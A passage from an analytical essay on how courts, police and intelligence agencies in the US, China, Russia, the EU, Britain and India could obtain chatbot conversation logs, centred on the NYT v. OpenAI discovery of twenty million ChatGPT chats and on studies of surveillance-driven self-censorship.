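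An agency might instead try to buy chats. Laperruque and Ringrose point out that American agencies already buy sensitive data from brokers to avoid going to court, and *Chatrie* did not expressly forbid such purchases. Nobody has shown that an agency has bought chats, but some browser extensions collect them. A bulk purchase of this data would let an analyst read many people's conversations without suspecting them of a crime, but it would cover only people who had installed one of these extensions.

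She would do better to ask the provider for totals, such as how many users in each state complain about the price of food or the conduct of ICE. OpenAI's privacy policy apparently allows such counts. The rules that protect individual chats might not apply to a total, because it is not the contents of anyone's message.

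## Civil lawsuits and the twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Someone who sues a chatbot provider may be able to read its customers' chats without suspecting any of them of a crime. In American civil cases, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The evidence must be relevant and the demand proportionate to the needs of the case, but neither side needs a warrant. The New York Times and other publishers used discovery to obtain twenty million ChatGPT conversations, the clearest known case of ordinary people's chats leaving a provider in bulk.

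The Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for using millions of its articles without permission to build their AI systems. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without a licence. The publishers wanted the chats to see how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The case is now one of several before a federal court in Manhattan, where Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence and District Judge Sidney Stein can overrule her.

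### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 Wang refused the publishers' request to make OpenAI preserve all its chats, but she asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the ones users had deleted. OpenAI answered that users wanted those chats gone and that privacy laws in many countries gave them that right. By May it still had not said whether it would keep them voluntarily. In an *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" everything it would otherwise delete, even if a privacy law required deletion.

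The order applied to both deleted and temporary chats, Belanger (2025) reported in *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. It covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most firms that built OpenAI's models into their own software. It left out ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and firms with contracts under which OpenAI would store nothing.

Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may be true of a few users, but most people who delete a chat about a rash or a divorce are not hiding copyright infringement.

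OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and the company went back to its usual 30-day limit. It kept the chats it had already set aside, which dated from April to September. These would be valuable to anyone studying hidden opinions, because they include things users had tried to erase.

### How many chats the publishers asked for

OpenAI compresses old chats for long-term storage and can search them only by a few details, such as the date, until it decompresses them. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample but argued for months about its size.

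| Date | Conversations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1.4 billion | The publishers proposed a sample of this size |
| June 2025 | 20 million | OpenAI made a counter-offer |
| July 2025 | 120 million | The publishers asked the court for more |
| November 2025 | 20 million | Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample |
| March 2026 | 88 million more | Wang ordered a second handover |

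The 20 million conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). They came only from consumer accounts, so the sample left out business accounts, university accounts and software firms.

### The case for and against handing them over

OpenAI did not want the publishers to read the whole sample. It proposed searching the conversations for keywords and for runs of words matching a published article, and handing over only the conversations these searches found. For the rest, it would use classifiers to report what people used ChatGPT for, without showing the publishers any text. The publishers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats were related to their articles, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

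Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 rejected this approach. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why its "exhaustive de-identification" and the court's protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with evidence, would not adequately protect users. She also cited a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to give music publishers a sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered to provide the sample.

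On 3 December Wang refused to reconsider and gave fuller reasons. She said that chats that reproduced articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that chats about anything else were relevant to OpenAI's fair-use defence. By this reasoning, even a conversation about somebody's divorce was relevant. She also found the handover proportionate, because the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held and users had the protections she had already described.

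In its objection to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that the users had no part in the case and no chance to speak for themselves. It cited a 2010 appeal ruling that a judge had gone too far by ordering the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls without limiting it to relevant ones. It also complained that Wang had let the Times withhold its staff's chats with OpenAI's models. The objection does not mention the Stored Communications Act, although courts have generally read that law as preventing civil litigants from getting the contents of emails from a provider.

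On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld Wang's orders as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Under this lenient test, a judge can uphold an order he would not have made himself. Stein distinguished the chats from wiretapped calls because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, the law firm Jones Walker reports.

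Stein's distinction resembles the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court refused to apply to phone location records in *Chatrie* six months later. But *Chatrie* concerns government searches, so it does not directly limit what a judge may order in a private lawsuit.

OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, and classifiers seem good enough for showing what people generally use ChatGPT for. But the publishers would have had to rely partly on searches and classifiers run by the company they were suing, and they soon accused OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could search.

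### What has happened since

OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has complied with the order. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million conversations. They dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these chats as anonymous and recently discovered, and says the two sides still had to discuss how to protect users' privacy.

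In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of misrepresenting its stores of "already de-identified and searchable" chats. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports the publishers' claim that OpenAI had samples of about 10 million and 78 million chats before the lawsuit began, and had already searched them for copied text while developing its filter. The publishers also allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of records it should have preserved. OpenAI denies hiding evidence. In August it told the court that the publishers were complaining about routine practices and mischaracterising events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

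If the publishers are right about the older samples, OpenAI was searching tens of millions of people's chats for its own purposes before any court asked it to. Searching chats for copied articles is easier than searching them for discontent, but both require a large store of readable text.

OpenAI's expert found only 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The publishers' experts also found very low rates. At the start of November 2026, the court had not decided whether OpenAI's copying was fair use, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

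### What a pollster would see in the sample

The sample is attractive for measuring opinion because, unlike a collection of donated chat histories, it does not depend on who volunteered. It would also contain about 54,000 conversations with political views if people stated them as often as they did in WildChat, in one conversation in 370. If each of those conversations came from a different person, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be less than half a percentage point.

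That precision would be misleading, because heavy users would be over-represented. If OpenAI removed everything that links conversations to each other, an analyst could not tell whether fifty complaints about rent came from fifty tenants or one. She would also struggle to weight the results by age or country. The sample also leaves out deleted and temporary chats, as the law firm Anderson Kill notes, so it would tend to miss the most cautious users.

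The redactions could be an even bigger problem. Darth Sahara reports the publishers' claim that OpenAI made about 19 billion automatic redactions, which left the sample almost unusable. That would be an average of 950 per conversation. Software that removes the name of a user's sister may also remove the president's, and a pollster can't do much with a complaint about an unnamed person.

The protective order limits the chats to use in the litigation and restricts who may see them, so the Times's lawyers could not pass them to its political reporters or sell them to a polling firm. OpenAI says it also set up access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing material that is not directly relevant. The publishers' lawyers and experts can still read the chats, and Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complains that nobody asked or notified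 the users.

### Why removing names is not enough

OpenAI's process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. According to sworn statements that OpenAI cites, the company did not design the process to remove private facts that do not directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances or confidential computer code. A woman's account of her miscarriage could therefore stay in the sample almost word for word.

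A federal appeals court in Chicago took this kind of harm seriously in 2004, when it refused to let the Justice Department obtain abortion patients' records, even with the names removed. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that a woman would feel her privacy had been invaded if strangers saw nude photographs of her online, even if they never learned her name.

Private facts can also identify people when combined. Suppose a user mentions that she is a pharmacist in a town of 20,000 people, has twins and is married to a sailor. The town may have fifteen pharmacists, two of them with twins, and only one of those with a husband at sea. A neighbour could recognise her immediately, and a stranger could probably find her on social media.

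OpenAI gave the court the example of AOL, an internet company that published the searches of 650,000 users without their names in 2006. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches. Chats are usually longer than searches and explain more, so they should be easier to trace to a person.

If the provider still had the original chats, it could identify people even more easily by searching them for the same wording, much as OpenAI found the account behind the Sherlock Holmes prompt in the Maine case. De-identification therefore protects users somewhat from the publishers' lawyers, but much less from a government that can make OpenAI run the search.

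A pollster who only wanted totals would have no reason to trace anyone. But she would need the text of the conversations to judge what people meant, and that text can reveal who they are.

### Should chats be privileged?

Legal privilege lets people keep certain confidential conversations out of court, such as those with their lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the fraud case in which prosecutors obtained a defendant's chats with Claude, Judge Jed Rakoff held that privilege did not cover the chats. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose data to the authorities. Heppner had also used Claude on his own initiative. Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their assistant.

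The point about the privacy policy is the weakest. Email companies also reserve the right to give data to the authorities, but people do not lose privilege by emailing their lawyers.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), the Michigan case that reached the opposite result, the judge relied on a different rule, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. Such material generally loses protection when it reaches an opponent or is likely to. The judge held that using ChatGPT did not forfeit the protection, because a chatbot is a tool and not a person. The decisions conflict less than they seem to, since the woman in *Warner* was representing herself, while Heppner had lawyers and had not been acting on their instructions.

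Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order. He said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. There is a good case for this when someone asks a chatbot about a lump or an arrest because she can't afford a professional. It seems unfair that her questions would be secret only if she could pay a doctor or lawyer.

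But lawyers and doctors can lose their licences for breaking their duties to the people who consult them, and a chatbot has no licence. A broad privilege would also hide useful evidence. Prosecutors might not have been able to use Darren Zhou's messages about killing his former girlfriend, and families suing OpenAI over a death might never see what ChatGPT had told the killer. The rule Altman proposed would therefore benefit his own company. A narrower privilege for medical and legal questions, with an exception for planned crimes, would avoid much of this, though judges would have to decide which parts of a rambling conversation it covered.

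Even that version would not cover most political opinions. Many American states already let a witness refuse to say in court how she voted in a secret ballot, but that rule would not obviously protect a chat in which she had told ChatGPT whom she voted for and why.

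## Access laws in China, Russia, Europe and elsewhere

American police generally need a judge's approval to read someone's chats, while Chinese police do not. In Britain, a minister and a judge can together allow the intelligence agencies to hold data about millions of people who are not suspected of anything. The table compares four legal systems. Most of these laws are older than chatbots, so some answers depend on whether a rule written for phone companies or online forums also covers chatbots.

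| | China | Russia | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must providers keep records? | Network logs, for at least six months | Yes, if the chatbot counts as a message service | No general duty | Only if a minister orders it, and not the text |
| Must users prove who they are? | Yes | Yes, on Russian sites | No general duty | No general duty |
| Who can demand chats? | Police, state security, regulators | Security service, police | Police and prosecutors | Police, intelligence agencies |
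| Must a court approve? | No | On paper | Yes, for the text | A minister and a judge, for the text |
| Can the state take data in bulk? | No clear bar | Yes, by direct access to networks | Not with e-Evidence orders | Yes, for intelligence agencies |
| Does the user find out? | Usually not | Usually not | Usually, though sometimes late | Usually not |

### China: logs and real names

China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). The Cybersecurity Law, amended with effect from January 2026, requires the companies that serve them to keep "relevant network logs" for at least six months, according to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,400)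 for a first failure and up to 10 million yuan for the worst failures.

The Chinese law does not mention the text of chats. China's 2018 rules on the security of online services, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), suggest that a log contains the account, the time and type of use, the network addresses, the user's device and anything the user has published. A chatbot company could arguably comply by recording that a woman in Chengdu was connected at 9:14 pm, without keeping what she asked.

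In China, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (AGORA, 2022) require companies whose software generates text, including question-and-answer dialogue, to review users' input by software or by hand. Companies that find "illegal or negative information" must store the records and report it to the authorities. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) add a duty to report users who use a chatbot for illegal activities, which can include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system.

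The records that companies must keep are therefore detailed about people who typed something forbidden and thin about everyone else, which makes them much more useful for policing than for measuring public opinion. However, a company may keep more than the law requires for its own reasons, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Chinese providers must also verify users' real identities under the 2022 provisions, for instance through a mobile number or an identity card number. A draft of the generative-AI measures, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), would have repeated this duty specifically for chatbots. The final version left it out, but the 2022 rule still applies. The Ministry of Public Security published a draft cybercrime law in January 2026 that would tighten real-name rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026). In June, NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the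 People's Republic of China* still listed the bill as not enacted.

Real names make it easy to find a person, and they would also help an analyst who only wanted totals. Researchers who guessed users' age and sex from their chats made many mistakes, but a Chinese identity number encodes its holder's birth date, sex and district of first registration. An analyst with those numbers could weight a sample properly, but still could not correct for critics who never mention politics.

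### China: who can demand the chats

Article 30 of China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to give "technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. The broader Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep that work secret.

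How much this allows is disputed. The phrase "in accordance with the law" could be a real limit, but the article doesn't mention a judge, a standard of evidence or a maximum amount of data. NCSC, the American counter-intelligence centre, concludes that China's data laws increase the state's access to companies and data inside the country. NCSC's job is to warn American firms about this risk, so it is likely to take a pessimistic view, but nothing in the wording of either article contradicts its conclusion.

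Police can also inspect internet companies in person. Under the *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (DigiChina, 2018), two officers with a notice that the county police had issued themselves could enter a company's premises and copy information related to their inspection. Regulators have similar access under the generative-AI measures, which require providers to give inspectors the "necessary" technical and data support.

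Services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity to mobilise people must assess their own security, and under the 2018 rules these assessments cover the arrangements for supplying data to regulators, police and state security. A chatbot in this category should therefore have a way to hand over data before it launches.

It must also join the algorithm registry. Companies file the service's name, its purpose, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. Officials learn from the filing how the software works and who is responsible for it, but they do not receive any chats.

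Chinese law gives users some protection. The generative-AI measures require providers to keep prompts confidential and forbid them to collect unnecessary personal information or pass prompts to others illegally. The Personal Information Protection Law generally requires state bodies to notify people whose data they process, except when the law requires secrecy or notice would obstruct their work. These exceptions presumably cover most police and intelligence requests.

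China's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI prohibited companies from profiling users based on what they typed, unless another law provided otherwise. A company could not, for example, have sorted its customers into contented and discontented from their chats. The final measures, published three months later, omit this ban, though general privacy law still applies.

The remaining obstacle to an official opinion survey is the Cybersecurity Law's rule that regulators may use information they obtain while protecting cybersecurity only for that purpose. Read strictly, this would stop them from counting complaints about the price of pork. But according to DigiChina's foreword to the 2018 rules, the Chinese government treats the danger of online services destabilising public opinion as a cybersecurity issue. Officials who share this view could easily regard measuring discontent as cybersecurity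 work.

### China's rules on companion chatbots

Companion chatbots imitate a friend, a partner or a relative, and people may tell them more than they would tell a program that writes their emails. In April 2026 five Chinese agencies, including the Ministry of Public Security, issued rules for these chatbots, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains. The rules took effect on 15 July and cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as care and company. Customer service, work assistants and study aids are exempt unless they also offer such interaction.

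City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Tokyo law firm's Japanese translation of China's rules on humanlike AI services, shows how closely providers have to monitor their users. Users must register and give details such as their age and an emergency contact. If a user's messages clearly show that he is about to kill himself, the provider must intervene and promptly call that contact. It must also act if a user is losing a large sum of money. A provider can detect these cases only if its software reads everyone's conversations.

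The widower can copy or delete his chat history. The provider needs his separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive personal details. It also needs his agreement to give his chats to third parties, unless the law provides otherwise, as the duty to assist the police does. The provider must also keep network logs, so some record of his visits would survive if he deleted the conversations.

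A companion service must submit a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator when it launches and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers the number and ages of users, how long they spend on the service, and how the provider handles people in extreme distress. The regulator shares the assessment with other departments.

None of this concerns political opinion, but the arrangement is close to what an official opinion count would need, because the company analyses the chats and the state receives a summary. A regulator could add a question about attitudes to local officials without asking for transcripts, though no published rule includes such a question.

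### Russia

Russia's security service, the FSB, has long had equipment inside the country's phone and internet networks. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that this system, called SORM, dates from the mid-1990s, records calls and text messages, tracks web browsing and keeps the data for years. Software now turns phone conversations into text, which is much easier to search.

Russian law requires the FSB to get a court order before it intercepts someone's communications. But the European Court of Human Rights found in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) that officers did not have to show the order to the phone company, and that the equipment let them intercept communications without one. Since the company received no request, it could not refuse an illegal interception.

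SORM alone is of limited use for reading chats because chatbot websites encrypt the connection between the user and the provider. Equipment at an internet company can show that a man in Kazan visited a chatbot at midnight, but not what he wrote. The FSB would have to get the text from the chatbot provider.

Another set of Russian laws may give the state access to chatbot conversations. Services that receive, transmit or process users' electronic messages must store them and help the FSB decrypt them. This wording seems broad enough to cover a chatbot, though it was written with messages between people in mind. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a case about the messaging service Telegram, the European Court of Human Rights described a duty to keep the contents of messages for six months and records of them for a year. It ruled that this violated the right to privacy, but Russia had left the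 court's system in 2022. Since December 2023, Russian websites have also had to register users in Russia through approved methods, such as a Russian phone number or the state services portal, so an account is usually easy to connect to a person.

If these laws apply to the Russian chatbots YandexGPT and GigaChat, the FSB could read their logs more easily than American police can read ChatGPT's. The Insider describes how the authorities censor the chatbots' answers but reports no case of the FSB reading users' conversations.

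### The European Union

In Europe, by contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it. The EU once made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, but its highest court struck that law down in 2014 and has since allowed such blanket retention only in narrow circumstances. No EU law requires chatbot providers in general to keep chats or check users' names.

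The GDPR gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions, which a company may process only with explicit consent or on another specific legal ground. Properly anonymous totals fall outside the regulation, so a provider could in principle publish the share of its users who criticise the government. But it would first need such a legal ground to sort people's chats by political opinion. The GDPR does not cover national security, which member states handle under their own laws.

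The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which began to apply on 18 August 2026, has made it easier for police in one member state to get data from a company in another. A court in Lyon investigating an arson, for example, can now send an order directly to a provider's representative in Ireland. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge must approve any order for the contents of messages, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The authorities must inform the person whose data they obtained, though they may delay this to protect the investigation.

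These orders are for particular criminal cases, so a ministry could not use one to survey the public. They also may not cover chatbots. The regulation applies to services that let users communicate with one another, and to services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A chatbot that saves years of conversations may belong in the second group, but a provider could argue that people use it for the answers and that the saved history is an extra.

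The Digital Services Act lets academics apply for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator checks that applicants are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. This is the only law in this comparison designed to let outsiders study large numbers of users without investigating individuals for wrongdoing.

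Research using data obtained under the EU's Digital Services Act must concern what the act calls systemic risks, which include threats to elections and public debate. A study of whether chatbots mislead voters would qualify, but a study of what voters believe probably would not. The act's rules for large platforms and search engines also don't fit chatbots neatly. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the act's threshold of 45 million. But even if the EU treats that feature as a search engine, researchers would not necessarily gain access to ordinary conversations about marriage or local politics.

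### Britain and India

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets a minister order communications companies to keep records of who used a service, when and from where, for up to a year. These orders do not cover the contents of messages. To read the contents, police or intelligence agencies normally need a warrant that a minister has issued and a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, has approved. Companies generally may not tell the user.

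The act also has rules for "bulk personal datasets", collections of data about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence agencies. A copy of twenty million chats would fit that description. An agency could keep and search it with a warrant from a minister and a judicial commissioner, for purposes such as national security or preventing serious crime, but not to find out how voters feel about the government. If an agency did that anyway, outsiders would have to rely on the official watchdog to notice.

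India's data-protection rules, issued in November 2025, go further than China's Cybersecurity Law in one respect: once they are fully in force, which is due in 2027, companies will have to keep personal data, as well as logs of how they processed it, for at least a year. One stated purpose is to let the state use the data for national security. Personal data can include what somebody typed into a chatbot. The government will also be able to forbid a company to disclose that it requested data.

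### When the chatbot is in another country

These powers work best on companies within a government's reach. If a nurse in Shenzhen uses ChatGPT through a VPN, software that disguises where a connection comes from, the Chinese police cannot send officers to OpenAI's office in San Francisco to copy her chats. American law also generally stops providers from giving the contents of communications directly to foreign governments. The police would have to ask the US Justice Department, which would need an American judge's approval, and a request to identify someone for criticising the Communist Party would almost certainly fail.

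Britain has an agreement with the United States that removes this obstacle in cases of serious crime. Since 2022, British authorities have been able to send orders directly to American companies. Each order must target a specific person or account, so authorities could use the agreement to help catch an arsonist but not to survey the public. Australia has a similar agreement.

A government without such an agreement can still seize the nurse's phone. It can also block the foreign service, which pushes people towards domestic ones. Library of Congress (2023) notes that the final version of China's generative-AI measures added an article that lets the internet regulator have "technical measures" taken against foreign services that break Chinese rules. According to Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the amended Cybersecurity Law also reaches further abroad than the old one, and Human Rights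 Watch criticises the draft cybercrime law for the same reason. Wider legal reach does not by itself give China access to an American company's logs, but it might frighten a company that has staff or customers there.

The Insider says that Moscow isolates its market because it wants chatbots to give answers it approves of, so access to logs is probably not the main reason for blocking. Even so, Russians who switch from ChatGPT to GigaChat move their conversations to a company the FSB can reach. American companies have also contributed to this shift, as OpenAI has long declined to offer ChatGPT in China or Russia.

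Foreigners who use Chinese chatbots face the same problem in reverse. DeepSeek, one of the best known, says in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China, where the duty to assist the police applies. But DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and an American firm that runs one on its own computers sends no chats to China.

### What governments are known to have done

No government is publicly known to have mined chatbot logs to find out what its population thinks. The Insider's survey of how six autocracies use AI describes cameras that recognise people by their walk and software that scans opposition channels on Telegram, but no mining of chatbot logs for this purpose. Abdalla says the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human-rights groups, is preparing a report on how governments obtain data from AI companies.

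There is better evidence that governments want to know what their citizens believe. The FSB commissioned a system called "Spider" from a company in Kazan to collect Russian and foreign news, combine it with the agency's own files, identify opposition figures and forecast protest moods early. The developers could not make it work, and the FSB suspended the project. According to The Insider, duty officers still write the daily summaries for their superiors with older tools. The FSB wanted to identify individuals and to produce something like an aggregate estimate of opinion, but it tried to do both from the news, which is a poor guide to private opinion in a country that censors its press.

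In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring posts about protests in Western countries. That October it reported banning others that had asked for help with proposals for surveillance systems, including one to search social media for political, ethnic and religious content and another to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. These requests show interest in automated monitoring, but of posts and travel records rather than chatbot conversations. OpenAI also had no proof that anyone built the systems.

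In a later case, OpenAI used its chat logs to learn about a government's activities. The Insider reports that in February 2026 the company blocked a Chinese user who had tried to plan a campaign against critics of China, including Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI examined users' prompts and uncovered a network of hundreds of employees and thousands of fake accounts. The user told a foreign company about a secret operation, presumably because he needed help with it, and his mistake is good evidence that chat logs can reveal what people would not say in public.

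China already has companies monitor private conversations on a large scale. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the exiled Hong Kong activist Nathan Law describes two cases that followed a conversation, caught by microphones, in which Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed how long people might live. A user of the messaging service WeChat sent a colleague a joke about immortality, and it never arrived. Another user tried the same phrase, and it was blocked too. Software that can block a joke could also count how many people tried to send it, but Law describes only the blocking.

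The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody is doing this, because the people involved would have good reason to keep quiet and Chinese intelligence law would require them to. It is still some evidence, since surveillance programmes do leak. Law cites leaked documents about Chinese monitoring technology, sold abroad, that scores internet users for suspicious behaviour and passes the results to human analysts. But that leak concerned network traffic, and companies have sold governments tools to monitor such traffic for decades, whereas chatbots have had a mass audience only since the end of 2022.

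## What people stop saying when they think they are read

Chat logs are informative because people type as if nobody will read them, but using the logs tends to reveal that somebody does. If police arrest a man for something he typed, his lawyer sees the evidence and reporters may see it too. Courts also unseal warrants, and contractors leak documents. A ministry that only counted opinions could keep its reading secret for longer, because its confidential reports wouldn't lead to trials. But many autocrats want people to know about surveillance because that knowledge discourages protest. This conflicts with measuring opinion, which requires people to forget that they are being read.

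Lawyers and social scientists call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful speech or inquiry because they think someone is watching. How much this distorts a count of opinions depends on how many people go quiet and how they differ from those who keep talking.

### An experiment in Kazakhstan

Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, measured this effect in Kazakhstan, where people have good reason to expect surveillance. In 2019 the government made people install a certificate that let it decrypt some of their internet traffic, and it requires them to register SIM cards with an identity document. Mass protests in January 2022 ended with more than 200 people dead and thousands under arrest.

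In November 2023, 5,025 people completed Karpa's online survey. A control group saw ordinary instructions. A second group read a short reminder that the government can access people's online activity, and a third read that encryption would keep their answers confidential. Karpa then asked everyone whether it was justified to join protests for political change, to help Russia avoid Western sanctions, and for Russia to invade Ukraine. As a check, Karpa also asked a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week. People could answer "justified", "not justified" or "prefer not to answer", and Karpa treats an increase in the last answer as self-censorship.

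The surveillance reminder reduced answers to the three sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points on average and had no effect on the question about working hours. The effect was largest and statistically clearest for the protest question. The promise of encryption made no detectable difference. The last two columns below show the results without people who refused to answer, as a pollster might calculate them.

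| Question | Refused: control group | Refused: after reminder | "Justified": control group | "Justified": after reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining protests | 29% | 33% | 45% | 44% |
| Helping Russia avoid sanctions | 32% | 34% | 44% | 45% |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 32% | 35% | 37% | 40% |

The reminder hardly changed the results a pollster would see. Approval of protest fell by only one point, because some opponents stopped answering as well as some supporters. Approval of the war rose by three points, since most of those who stopped answering would have opposed it, but a change that small could be due to chance.

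The experiment probably understates how much people hide. It measures only how much a reminder adds to people's existing fear, and nearly a third of the control group refused to answer the sensitive questions even without a reminder, though some of them may have had no opinion. More than 28,000 people started the experiment, and the most cautious may have left before they reached the reminder. Reading a paragraph about surveillance is also much less frightening than hearing that police have arrested a neighbour over his chats.

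The reminder also affected some groups much more than others. Among the third of respondents who followed foreign media, it increased refusals by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 points among everyone else. By my arithmetic, that third accounted for roughly three-quarters of the extra refusals. Higher education made no clear difference.

Karpa's explanation is that people who follow foreign news know which opinions depart from the official line and could get them into trouble. But these people were also 12 points less likely than others to refuse in general, so they had more room to become guarded. The others may already have been too guarded for a reminder to change much. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

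*Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa's summary of the study, concludes that polls in autocracies will overstate support for the government. The table suggests that one reminder of surveillance would not make them overstate it by much. The lost answers matter more to police looking for opponents, because the people who go quiet include those who know most about what the government has done.

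It may also be hard to win back people's trust once they think someone is reading. Karpa suggests that people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it. Respondents may also have doubted the promise of encryption, given the government's record and because the survey paid them through their registered phone numbers. Karpa argues that privacy technology is no solution to surveillance, but the experiment tested only a paragraph about encryption, not a system people had reason to trust.

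A survey records when someone declines to answer a question, but if a woman decides not to ask a chatbot about a protest, her chat log contains no sign of that decision.

### Searching and reading after Snowden

The best-known studies of chilling effects concern search engines and Wikipedia. On 6 June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency. The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. The surveillance was already under way, so researchers could study the effect of people learning about it.

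Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, followed 282 Google search terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its trading partners. Some terms came from a Department of Homeland Security list for monitoring social media, some were embarrassing, and some were just popular. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get them into trouble.

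After the leaks, searches fell for terms rated more likely than average to get someone into trouble with the American government. They fell by about two points on an index that averaged 13 across all terms, which the paper describes as a drop of roughly 10%. The drop was larger in the United States than elsewhere. Americans did not search less for terms that might get them into trouble with a friend, which suggests they were thinking about the government. The same test on June 2012 showed no such drop, so the time of year probably doesn't explain it.

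The size of the fall in searches is less certain than its direction because Google publishes a relative index, not search counts. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called it a "wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, and described the change as small. Even after a 10% fall, 90% of the searches would remain.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used Wikipedia because it publishes actual page views. He tracked 48 English articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. Their views dropped by more than 30% in June 2013, or by just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during two conflicts in Gaza. However, overall views of English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% that month, which leaves roughly ten percentage points that the general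 decline does not explain.

Penney also found signs of a lasting change. With the Hamas article excluded, monthly views had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the leaks and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards. Articles about infrastructure and domestic security agencies showed no comparable change of direction. But the reversal disappears if the Hamas article is included, and interest in terrorism might have faded for other reasons. The evidence is therefore stronger for an immediate drop than for a lasting one.

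*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) found that Americans soon lost interest in protecting themselves. In the week after the first Snowden reports, the share of users of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. When Prince George was born in July 2013, the share searching for the royal baby rose by 1.5 percentage points in a day. Tor, a tool that hides what people do online, gained at most 15,000 American users in the first six weeks after the reports.

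These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Preibusch mainly measured whether people sought out privacy, while the other two studies measured whether they avoided risky subjects. Skipping an article about dirty bombs takes no effort, unlike installing Tor.

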